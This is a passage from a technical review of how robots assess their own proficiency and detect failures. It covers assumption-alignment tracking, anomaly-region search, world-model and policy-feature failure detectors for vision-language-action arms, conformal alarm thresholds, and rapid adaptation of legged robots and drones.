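The reassessment reuses the world model, so it helps only if the robot can find the missing fact and add it to the model. For the threshold tests, Conlon and colleagues gave the simulated robot a sensor that recognized both the rough ground and the wall. In the laboratory, they put a printed marker on the box so that the camera could identify it.

Suppose instead that the warehouse robot has 20 m to drive within 60 s. Its model predicts a speed of 0.5 m/s, but a slippery film that the robot cannot detect cuts this to 0.25 m/s. The first forecast is 40 s. After 8 s the robot is 2 m behind and the monitor raises an alarm. The new simulation starts from the robot's true position but still assumes 0.5 m/s, so it forecasts a total of 44 s, which is within the limit. The drive will actually take 80 s. Each further alarm adds 4 s to the forecast, which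 does not exceed the limit until the sixth alarm, 48 s into the drive.

Replacing the stored predictions also resets the residual to zero, so the robot treats every alarm as a new event. Six consecutive alarms caused by the robot being behind are much stronger evidence than one. If the software had also adapted its speed estimate at the first alarm, it would have forecast 80 s immediately.

The robot must also be able to wait during a reassessment. If it kept driving at 0.5 m/s for the 46 seconds a reassessment can take, it would travel 23 m on an outdated forecast. In their main experiments, Conlon and colleagues counted only driving time, not reassessment time, toward the 60-second limit.

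They also demonstrated hand-back ten times with the real robot. A box appeared in its path, and the robot stopped. Its position then fell further behind the prediction until the monitor triggered a reassessment, which produced "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot around the box with a game controller and returned control. After another reassessment the robot reported "very good confidence", and the supervisor let it finish on its own. Each run had a limit of 100 s, including assessment. At the average of 46 s measured in simulation, two reassessments would take 92 s.

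The supervisor was Conlon, the first author, who knew a box would appear. The researchers had also given the robot no way to drive around obstacles by itself, so it always needed help. The demonstrations show that the parts of the system work together, but not whether confidence reports improve a supervisor's decisions. The camera had already identified the box, and a simple "path blocked" message might have worked just as well and arrived sooner. Conlon and colleagues say full studies with human participants are still needed.

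### Checking the designers' assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking estimates the outcome from past runs, without simulating the task again. Gautam and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested it more widely. The designers list the conditions the robot's software relies on, for example that camera images are up to date, that the robot moves straight when it drives forward, and that nothing else in the room moves. They then write a small program, called an alignment checker, for each condition. A few progress checkers track how the task is going, for example by measuring the robot's average speed.

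The software looks for past moments with similar checker results and finds out how much longer than planned the rest of those runs took. It then calculates

predicted total time = time so far + planned time remaining × η,

where η is the slowdown in a similar past run. Suppose 40 s have passed, the planner expects another 100 s and the limit is 200 s. If the five most similar cases had slowdowns of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5, the predicted totals are 160, 170, 180, 220 and 290 s. Three of the five are within the limit, so the probability of success is 60% if all five count equally. (The actual method gives more weight to closer matches.)

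With the slippery film, this approach could work better than simulating again. The robot does not have to know why it is slow, as long as it has been slow in a similar way before.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- A simulated robot drove to its charger in four mazes, with 41 runs in each. The researchers varied the camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and sideways drift, then trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on the other two.
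- A simulated robot crossed a grid with false beliefs about, for example, where the walls were. There were 50 runs for each set of beliefs.
- A Sawyer robot arm had 300 s to arrange nine blocks on a table. In 20 of the 30 training runs and 20 of the 30 test runs, the researchers changed the camera settings.

In the four driving mazes, the rate of violated assumptions correlated with completion time, with coefficients from 0.78 to 0.89. Alignment checkers could distinguish future successes from failures early in the task, especially when the camera covered the whole area. Progress checkers generally took longer, because a robot has to do badly for a while before its average speed reflects it.

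Sudden changes mid-run revealed the weaknesses of each kind. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 s, the prediction from the alignment checkers dropped at once, but the one from the progress checkers responded slowly. In another run, they damaged the simulated robot's drive so badly that the robot went in circles. The checkers detected the violation, but the software kept predicting success for a long time because the past runs included only milder drift.

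For the first minute of the Sawyer arm's task, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects did not work properly, so the alignment checkers still predicted success. The progress checkers predicted failure within 30 to 40 s because the arm was making no progress. The arm finished in time once the person stopped, so that prediction was right only while the interference continued.

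The method takes a lot of work. For the driving task, the self-assessment code was more than 2,700 lines long, compared with about 1,100 for the code that drove the robot. Cao and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone gave good predictions with much less effort. But designers still need to know the software well, and must rely on progress checkers for any assumptions they miss.

In 2021, Ramesh, Chiou and Stolkin proposed a related idea called "robot vitals", in which software monitors several signs of degraded performance and reports the robot's health to its human teammates. Cao and colleagues interpret the vitals as checks on assumptions about the output of the robot's decision-making software. Unlike assumption-alignment tracking, the vitals do not forecast the outcome of the task.

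### Predicting whether the prediction is right

The robot that drove in circles was overconfident because it had no similar experience. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second program that estimates whether the first prediction is correct. It uses four numbers:

- the distance to the most similar past cases;
- the probability that the first program gives to its own prediction;
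- the cost so far, such as time, as a share of the predicted total;
- the share of the task already completed.

The researchers tested it on the driving and block tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

| | Driving: AUROC | Driving: calibration error | Blocks: AUROC | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
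| First program with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second program | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Cao and colleagues present both changes as improvements. Calibration error clearly fell, although standard methods of correcting probabilities did about as well. The AUROC figures aren't directly comparable, because the first program distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, while the second distinguishes correct predictions from incorrect ones. The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore doesn't mean that the robot became better at predicting failure. The software could reverse predictions that are probably wrong, but Cao and colleagues leave combining the two programs to future work.

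The block data consist of 13,844 moments from only about 60 runs, and moments from the same run are very similar. The data cover only normal runs and camera failures. The distance to past cases should in principle reveal a problem as unfamiliar as the severe wheel damage, but this experiment did not test that.

### Searching for the situations where a model fails

Some models are accurate in most situations and wrong in a few. To find those few, Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons (2014), in *Focused optimization for online detection of anomalous regions*, developed a program that searches for groups of similar situations in which the results depart from the predictions. Each group is a region in a space of features such as position and speed. The program scores a region with a likelihood ratio:

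(probability of the region's results if the model is off there) / (probability of the same results if the model is right).

For the numerator, it uses the error that best fits the results. It then adjusts the region's shape, usually an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, to maximize the ratio.

Mendoza (2017), in *Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction*, gives the example of a simulated robot that putts golf balls from random positions. The robot's model predicts that 80% of putts will succeed, but an invisible bump causes many shots taken from behind it to miss. If only two of ten shots from there succeed, that result is about 4,000 times as likely under a success rate of 20% as under one of 80%.

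A figure of 4,000 is not decisive, because the program can choose from a huge number of regions and one of them will always look bad by chance. The natural logarithm of 4,000 is about 8, whereas in Mendoza's trials the logarithm for the worst-looking region reached about 21 even when nothing was wrong. The program therefore sets its threshold by running the same search on normal data.

When the success rate dropped from 80% to 20%, the best region was fairly accurate after about ten shots from behind the bump. It contained about 80% of the affected shots, and about 80% of the shots inside it were affected. The program needed far more data to be sure of smaller drops.

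In robot soccer, the regions had five dimensions: an opponent's position and velocity relative to the ball, and the speed of the pass. After finding a region, the software corrected its predictions only there and used them to choose later passes. In a detailed simulator, Mendoza and colleagues measured about 10% fewer failed passes over the first 50 passes and about 40% fewer after a few hundred. A 20-minute game allows at most 540 passes, so a team could benefit within a single game. A much shorter test on real robots showed a similar trend. Some of the regions also revealed flaws in the team's formula for predicting interceptions, although the engineers had not been looking for them.

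Mendoza also tested the method on CoBots, service robots that had driven more than 1,000 km around university buildings. The method detected that a robot was moving incorrectly in one corridor, and that another fault affected only left turns. The robot recorded many features, with no indication of which ones mattered, so the method started with none and added them one at a time, choosing the most promising each time. This found the faults much more reliably than searching all the features at once.

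The same search could help the robot that drags a sack on a rope. If direction is among the recorded features, the program would find that the errors occur on forward drives, even if nobody suggested comparing directions.

### Surprises that the experimenters chose

Experimenters who choose the surprises usually also choose the robot's sensors and what it monitors, which can make detection easier than in normal use. The 2023 delivery robot monitored craters and dust, the only things the researchers changed. The 2024 robot monitored its position, and both surprises slowed or stopped it. Neither monitor would have reacted to something like the spilled paint. The 2025 tests by Isaku and colleagues had the same limitation, since the researchers chose the weather and the noise.

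Trials of this kind can show that a method detects a particular fault and how much data and computation it needs. They cannot show what share of the situations nobody anticipated it will detect. They also reveal little about false alarms. Even if a robot completes 20 healthy episodes without one, the true rate could be as high as 14% per episode (the upper 95% confidence limit).

A better test hides the faults from the people who build the monitor. Mendoza did this with a NASA simulator of a spacecraft landing that contained 12 anomalies. He set the alarm threshold at the level that 95% of normal landings stayed below. The monitor detected nine anomalies every time and two some of the time, and it consistently missed one.

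This is stronger evidence than more successes with known faults would be, because the developers could not tailor the program to the anomalies. But there were only 12 anomalies. If they were a random sample, the share that the program always detects could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. All 12 were also anomalies that a simulator can produce, which leaves out anything the simulator's designers did not think to include.

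## Experiments: failure detectors for learned manipulation policies

A robot arm that runs on a learned policy usually has no expectation to compare with what happens. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that mapping camera images and written instructions directly to actions gives a robot no explicit way to anticipate the consequences of those actions.

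A monitor can't simply compare the policy's commands with the correct ones either, because several actions may be right. An arm can reach around a bottle on the left or the right. If its plans switch between the two, it may be about to knock the bottle over, or it may just be settling on a route.

Most of the policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks built on models of images and text. With a VLA, the robot plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carries out some or all of it, then takes new images and plans again. Typical tasks are stacking cubes, folding cloth and putting groceries in a basket.

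### Four signals of trouble

Monitors for these policies use four kinds of signal, alone or together:

- Disagreement between successive plans. If each plan covers 16 steps and the robot plans again after eight, the second half of one plan and the first half of the next cover the same moments. Large differences suggest that the policy has no stable plan.
- Features inside the policy. A small classifier learns which of the network's internal values tend to occur in failed runs.
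- Unfamiliar input. The monitor measures how far the current images or features are from those in the training data or in successful runs. As with any out-of-distribution check, an unfamiliar scene may be harmless.
- A world model's forecast. A separate network predicts what will happen if the robot carries out its plan, and the monitor scores the prediction.

For each signal, later teams still compare their work with an early method. Sentinel, by Agia and colleagues (2024), samples many plans at each step, compares the parts that overlap, and adds a vision-language model that answers questions about the video. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues (2025), detects unfamiliar input and needs no examples of failure. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues (2025), trains a classifier on policy features. Huihan Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a dynamics model together with a failure classifier, so their software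 could simulate the next actions and check the result for failure.

### How Foresight scores a forecast

In June 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, presented a detector for long tasks. It works as follows:

1. Each time the policy plans a chunk, the detector takes the last eight camera frames and the planned actions.
2. A world model called V-JEPA 2-AC turns the frames into features and predicts the features that should follow if the robot carries out the plan. It does not generate images.
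3. A small transformer network takes all the predictions since the start of the run and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. The detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold that varies over the course of the run.

The transformer learns from past runs, each labeled only as a success or a failure. Every moment of a failed run gets the label "failure", with a weighting that encourages early alarms.

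Foresight learns which forecasts tend to occur in failed runs. It never subtracts the forecast from the outcome, so it is not a pure surprise detector. If the world model correctly predicts that an empty gripper will arrive over the basket, there is no surprise, but the score should still be high. Zhang and colleagues describe one alarm, after a robot dropped a book, as predicted and observed states drifting apart, but the score doesn't include that difference.

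They tested it on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Long has ten tabletop tasks, with 500 runs for each policy. ManiSkill-Long has four tasks and 319 runs, and BEHAVIOR-1K has four household tasks and 400 runs. A successful run takes 253 steps on average in LIBERO-Long and 8,557 in BEHAVIOR-1K, where the robot also has to move between rooms.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Foresight reached 94% on LIBERO-Long, 80% on ManiSkill-Long and 78% on BEHAVIOR-1K. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because each method used the alarm setting that gave it the best balanced accuracy across the same test folds used for evaluation.

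The real-robot tests of Foresight used 404 recorded runs from four policies on two arms. Foresight's AUROC was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.79 for the three policies on one arm and 0.89 for the fourth policy on the other. It ranked first in three of the four comparisons, but on the second arm it beat FAIL-Detect by only 0.01, with just 44 runs.

A detector trained on one policy did not always work on another. Training on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and testing on a policy called ACT gave an AUROC of 0.94. The reverse gave 0.56, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, picks up the next one and comes back for the first, while ACT usually fails after a miss. A detector trained only on ACT could mistake such a recovery for a failure.

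Each check takes about 0.18 s on an H200 data-centre chip. This is fast enough to run once per plan, but it would be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

Other detectors come closer to pure surprise. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* uses scores such as a world model's error in reconstructing camera images. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the world model's own uncertainty, which is available before the outcome. ContactGuard also has a separate world model but is more like Foresight. Its world model predicts the features that a planned action chunk will produce, and ContactGuard cancels the chunk before contact if a trained classifier flags a failure.

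Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-FAIL* that comparing predicted and actual observations directly requires an extra trained model, and that with camera images the comparison is noisy and takes a lot of computation. A moving shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the task, while a cup that has slipped 2 cm in the gripper changes very few. Predicting features instead of pixels reduces this problem only if the features represent the cup's position but not the shadow.

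### How successful runs set the alarm level

Every detector needs a threshold above which its score raises an alarm. Most of these teams use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs. Unlike the chi-square test, it does not assume that the errors are Gaussian.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use a simple version. They take n successful runs that the detector did not train on, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. If α is the permitted false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score in position

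(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose a robot has made nine successful runs, with these highest scores:

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.55.

For α = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.38. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten runs. Its score exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the probability of a false alarm is 20%. For α = 10%, the threshold is 0.55. For α = 5%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores. A guarantee of 5% needs at least 19 successful runs.

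The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of nine runs that the robot might have made, so any particular threshold may do worse. With nine runs and α = 20%, there is about a one in ten chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 37%.

Foresight's threshold also varies with time, because some moments look risky even in successful runs. At each step it is

average score + c × usual spread,

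where both terms come from successful runs and c is large enough that only the permitted share of those runs ever crosses the line. Suppose scores average 0.1 with a spread of 0.05 while the arm approaches a cup, and 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 during the grasp. If c is 2, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.7, so a score of 0.4 raises an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp.

A changing threshold can make a detector accurate even when its scores separate failures from successes poorly. In one test on LIBERO-Long, Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on one policy and tested it on another. Balanced accuracy was 90%, but the AUROC, calculated from each run's highest score, was only 0.64. A fixed threshold could reach that accuracy only with an AUROC of at least 0.80, so much of the accuracy must come from the changing threshold. This is possibly because failed runs tend to last longer,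 in which case a timer might do nearly as well.

The number of successful runs also limits how low a false-alarm rate conformal prediction can guarantee. The data split that Zhang and colleagues describe leaves only about 25 successful runs for setting the threshold on LIBERO-Long and about 10 on ManiSkill-Long. The lowest limits that can be guaranteed with this many runs are 4% and 9%, but they set the limit at 2% for both.

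### When the guarantee lapses

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. Suppose someone moves a lamp and every score rises by 0.2, although the robot works as well as before. With 0.2 added to their scores, six of the nine runs above would exceed the threshold of 0.38. The false-alarm rate would be about 67% instead of 20%, and the method would not detect the change.

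In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector 14 times on different selections from a large set of simulated tasks and set conformal thresholds for several false-alarm limits. On familiar tasks, the actual false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in 57–71% of cases. This is compatible with the theory, which limits only the average rate. On new tasks, the rate stayed within the limit in at most 21% of cases.

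An ordinary conformal threshold also provides no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore used a stricter procedure that controls both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures detected in time. It returns no threshold if the data can't support both targets, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 cases. When it returned one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases on new tasks. Part of this improvement may come from leaving out the hardest cases.

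Controlling both rates lets us calculate how often an alarm is correct. Suppose one run in ten fails, and the detector catches 70% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 20%. In 100 runs it will raise 7 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so 28% of its alarms will be correct. In many of these experiments, the robot fails in about half of its runs, so alarms are correct more often than they would be on a robot that rarely fails.

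### Checking an action before the robot carries it out

*WAtcher*, presented by Shan, Ma and colleagues in November 2026, checks each action chunk before the robot moves. The robot's policy already contains a video model that can predict the result of a given chunk. A small network called Safe-Guard estimates the risk from this prediction, the current images, the robot's position and the planned commands. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away a short distance and plans again.

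Safe-Guard learns from hazards rather than failed tasks. A collision counts as a hazard even if the robot finishes the task, while a harmless failure does not. The researchers altered good demonstrations, for example by lowering the gripper into the table or opening it slightly while it carried something, and recorded the result. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

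On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard detected 92.5% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of the safe chunks. On a separate set of 300 questions, its balanced accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-6-Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, two general-purpose AI models that had no training for the task.

More importantly, it prevented hazards while the robot was running. In 400 simulated trials of four training tasks in new scenes, the share with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8%. The researchers' version of ContactGuard reduced it to 15.3% while rejecting the same share of chunks. In a smaller experiment, rejecting chunks at random had little effect, so the benefit does not come just from backing away often.

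Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on a real arm in 60 situations likely to cause a hazard. Hazards occurred in 43 of them without Safe-Guard and 6 with it. Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. In a separate test of five ordinary tasks, the success rate was 74.0% with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it, so the checks reduced success only slightly.

The video forecast accounted for part of the improvement. Without it, Safe-Guard left hazards in 16.8% of the 400 simulated trials and in 13 of the 60 real situations. The forecast helped most with objects that slip or fall, where it added 7.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy, compared with 2.6 for collisions. The arm's planned position often implies a collision, but a slip may be visible only in the predicted result.

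### Detectors without a world model

VLA-FAIL combines two signals and needs no examples of failure. The first measures how far the policy's features are from those in its training data, using the same formula as the normalized squared residual q. The second measures disagreement between overlapping plans, averaged over time because one change of plan may be harmless. The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold. It added only 1–2% to the policies' planning time.

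Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks with two VLAs, using about 80 runs per policy. Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a detector can find most failures while most of its alarms are correct. The combined detector scored between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5 and between 0.86 and 1.00 with the other VLA. It often matched or beat methods that sample 32 plans at each step, which were too slow to run in real time.

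The researchers recommend the combination because each signal does poorly on some tasks, but their results support this recommendation only weakly. With π0.5, plan disagreement alone averages 0.83 over the six tasks, compared with 0.77 for the combination. It does slightly worse than the combination on two difficult tasks but much better on two others. However, plan disagreement can't be computed if the robot always finishes one chunk before planning the next.

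ActProbe uses only the planned actions. Its first signal is the mean squared difference between overlapping plans. Suppose one plan puts the gripper at 30, 31 and 32 cm over three steps, and the next plan puts it at 30, 33 and 36 cm for the same steps. The differences are 0, 2 and 4 cm, and their mean square is about 6.7 cm². The second is the overall size of the planned commands, because unusually large corrections often come before a failure.

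Huang and colleagues say that these two signals are enough for early detection. In simulation, the AUROC after the first quarter of a run averaged 0.76, with an advantage of 9 percentage points over a version of SAFE on new tasks. But their network also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the written instruction. In one set of tests, the AUROC averaged 0.77 over five types of task with the instruction and 0.67 without it, barely above the 0.66 for SAFE. The actions clearly carry information about failure, but much of ActProbe's advantage in these tests came from the instruction.

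It also did poorly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained it in simulation on one robot, then tested it without further training on a different, real robot in 24 attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects. It was right 11 times, while random guessing would average 12. SAFE was right 5 times, and a version of Sentinel's plan comparison was right only once. Reversing that last detector's answers would have made it right 23 times, so its alarm threshold was probably far off for the new robot.

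### Warnings before the failure

A correct alarm may still come too late to prevent a failure. Many studies measure the time of the alarm as a fraction of the run, but an alarm 40% of the way through could come before or after the robot drops a cup. Zhang and colleagues report no lead times for Foresight. WAtcher's lead time is short by design because Safe-Guard looks only about one second ahead, which is enough time to cancel a movement but not to call a person.

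Podolinsky and colleagues used an AI model to label when each failure began in videos of 3,180 runs, and counted only alarms raised by that point. They averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20% on this measure.

On new tasks in simulation, their own detector scored between 39% and 48%. On a real robot, it scored 26% and SAFE scored 25%, so neither gave much useful early warning. ActProbe scored between 14% and 30% on new simulated tasks, so its signals may respond mainly after a failure has begun.

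The training labels may be part of the problem. When every moment of a failed run is labelled "failure", the detector also learns from normal movements before the mistake and from its obvious aftermath. Podolinsky and colleagues train only on the part before the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps one label per run but trains the detector toward two goals. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one, and the average score within a failed run should be higher after the score's sharpest rise than before it. In their tests, the full method raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with giving every moment in a run the same label.

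### World models against cheaper signals

The fairest comparison is between detectors that score the same runs. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors in the simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives the results for *World Model Failure Classification*, which they trained only on successful runs.

| Test | Foresight | Policy features (SAFE) | Unfamiliar input | World model without failure labels |
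|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The detectors performed about equally well on the two shorter benchmarks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, Foresight did slightly better than SAFE and much better than the world model without failure labels. The two detectors that learned from failures did best there, so the labels may matter more than the world model. The detector closest to pure surprise did not beat the signals that take less compute in any of the three tests.

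Liu, Qing and colleagues (October 2026) compared their detector, ReAP, with eight others. One part of ReAP estimates the risk from the current images. The other predicts how the planned actions will change the image features and estimates the risk from the predicted features. ReAP raises an alarm if either part does. The main score rewards early detection and penalizes false alarms, and a monitor that never raises an alarm gets 0.5.

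ReAP had the highest score in all four simulated settings, with an average of 0.71. Its advantage came from earlier alarms, since at least one other detector had better balanced accuracy in three of the four. On real robots, ReAP scored highest for stacking plates and picking up cubes, while SAFE scored higher for folding cloth.

ReAP's forecast added only a little. The part that uses current images scored within 0.03 of the full system in every simulated setting. The forecasting part scored 0.49 when trained only to forecast features, which is no better than never raising an alarm, and 0.68 when also trained on failure labels. This shows that learning to forecast is not enough to recognize a coming failure, but it doesn't directly test surprise, because ReAP never compares the forecast with the outcome.

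A forecast is still valuable when the robot has to judge an action it has not yet taken, as WAtcher's results for slipping objects show. Forecasting adds little computation if the policy already contains a suitable video model, as WAtcher's does, or if the predictor is small, like ReAP's, which adds 14 milliseconds per plan. For a robot that only needs an alarm during a run, the evidence so far favors starting with policy features or plan disagreement and adding a world model if those miss too many failures.

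### Failures unlike those in training

Many of these tests are easier than real use because the detector was trained on failures of the same tasks. Every task in Foresight's tests also appeared in its training data. ReAP's main results do not separate familiar tasks from new ones.

Accuracy usually falls when researchers do hold out tasks. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy dropped from 92% to 76% on four new tasks, although it still reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 29.8% to 17.3%. The largest change Podolinsky and colleagues tested was removing a whole skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects, from the training data, which lowered the score for timely alarms from 68% to 39%.

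Detectors based on unfamiliarity can lose the most accuracy on new tasks, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when it goes well. Park and colleagues found that the balanced accuracy of one feature-distance method fell from 67% to 51% on new LIBERO tasks, while that of their own detector fell from 85% to 83%. But on another benchmark, two of the unfamiliarity methods did better on the new tasks, and their own detector fell from 86% to 71%.

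A robot arm may fail at a new task in familiar ways. Whatever the object, an arm often fails by missing it, letting it slip or putting it in the wrong place, and a detector trained on labelled failures has many examples of these to learn from. VLA-FAIL trains without failure examples, so its results depend less on whether the test failures resemble earlier ones. Seligmann and colleagues also tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to familiar simulated tasks, and it performed about as well as methods that use more resources. But they warn that it can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instructions, because the features may look normal and each plan may agree with the last.

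## Experiments: robots that adapt or repair their model after a surprise

A robot can sometimes handle a surprise on its own by changing how it moves or what it predicts. The best-tested robots do this within a minute or two, and some within a second. But engineers prepared most of each recovery in advance, in simulation or a wind tunnel, and that preparation largely determines how much surprise the robot can handle.

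### Trying out a stored repertoire of gaits

A walking robot with a broken leg can look for a gait that still works. Cully, Clune and colleagues tested this on a six-legged robot with 18 motors in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Beforehand, a program simulated 40 million variations of the intact robot's gait, which took about two weeks on one computer. It sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each type. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

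When the robot senses that it has slowed down, it uses the map as follows:

1. It chooses a gait that has a high predicted speed or is unlike those it has already tried.
2. It walks for a few seconds and measures its speed.
3. It uses the residual to correct the predictions for that gait and similar ones.
4. It stops once a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

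If we ignore measurement noise, the correction after the first trial is

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed),

where similarity is 1 for the gait just tested and close to 0 for very different gaits. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait, but the robot manages only 0.05 m/s. For a gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.29 m/s, the prediction falls to 0.09 m/s. A very different gait keeps its prediction of 0.25 m/s, so the robot tries that next. One bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits, such as those that rely on the missing leg.

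The table compares the adapted gaits with a standard hand-designed one. Each speed after adaptation is the median of 40 runs on the real robot.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
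| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The standard gait is a weak baseline because it could not adapt, but even with two legs missing, the robot kept about half its undamaged speed. Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 s and eight trials, and 95% of runs needed no more than 134 s. The same method let an eight-jointed arm drop a ball into a bin despite 14 combinations of joint faults, usually within 30 s.

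The robot never diagnoses the damage, so engineers don't need a list of possible faults. But the robot learns only that some gaits are slow, and if speed is its only measure, it may choose a gait that overheats a damaged motor. The stopping rule is also relative to the robot's remaining predictions. These fall as trials go badly, so the robot may end up accepting a gait that barely moves it. An engineer should add a minimum speed below which the robot stops and asks for help.

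The method also needs a robot with redundant parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, reset-free trial and error, which uses the same kind of map. The paper notes that good gaits for an intact robot remain useful after damage mainly in complex robots, such as humanoids and those with many legs. A warehouse robot with two driven wheels has few other ways to move if one comes off. Work on damaged legged robots continues, for example in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025).

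### Adjusting a drone to the wind

A drone can't afford eight bad trials, so it has to adjust while it flies. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used a controller that estimates the force of the wind as

force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The φ terms come from a trained network and depend on how the drone is moving, while the coefficients a depend on the wind. During flight the software updates only the coefficients, using both the error in the predicted force and the drone's distance from its intended path. This is parameter adaptation, but with a formula learned from data.

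The training data were 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. The drone then flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel, in winds up to twice as strong. The table shows its average distance from the path in centimetres. The middle column is for the same adaptation method without the trained network.

| Wind (m/s) | Neural-Fly | Without trained network | Conventional controller |
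|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| 8.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 14.7 |
| 12.1 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 21.6 |
| Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 28.2 |

The error grew steadily outside the training range, with no sudden loss of control. The trained network helped less in strong steady winds, cutting the error by 22% at 12.1 m/s compared with 42% in still air.

Whether an error of 8.7 cm matters depends on the task. In another test, the drone flew through gates with a clearance of about 10 cm, but the wind averaged only 3.1 m/s. In a 12.1 m/s wind, it would have had almost no margin.

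The controller also worked with a network trained on data from a different drone that weighed about half as much. But the tests did not include damage. Adaptation might hide a chipped propeller, as it can hide a loose wheel.

### Inferring terrain and load from half a second of walking

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. A policy learned to walk while receiving 17 true values describing the situation, such as friction, load and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers. A real robot can't measure most of the 17 values, so a second network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. Training took about 27 hours on a desktop computer and simulated nearly 1.3 billion steps.

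In simulated tests slightly beyond the training ranges, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 52.1% without the adaptation network and 76.2% when it received the true values. A version that estimated all 17 values directly reached only 56.5%. The robot evidently doesn't need to identify exactly what has changed to walk well, perhaps because different causes often call for the same response.

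Some of the tests on the real robot went much further:

- It carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, although training stopped at 6 kg.
- With plastic on its feet, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs.
- It walked down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training included no stairs.

The indoor comparisons used at most five trials per method, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% (the lower 95% confidence limit). Kumar and colleagues report failures after sudden drops on stairs and when rocks obstructed several legs. The robot had no camera, so it could react to a step only after feeling it.

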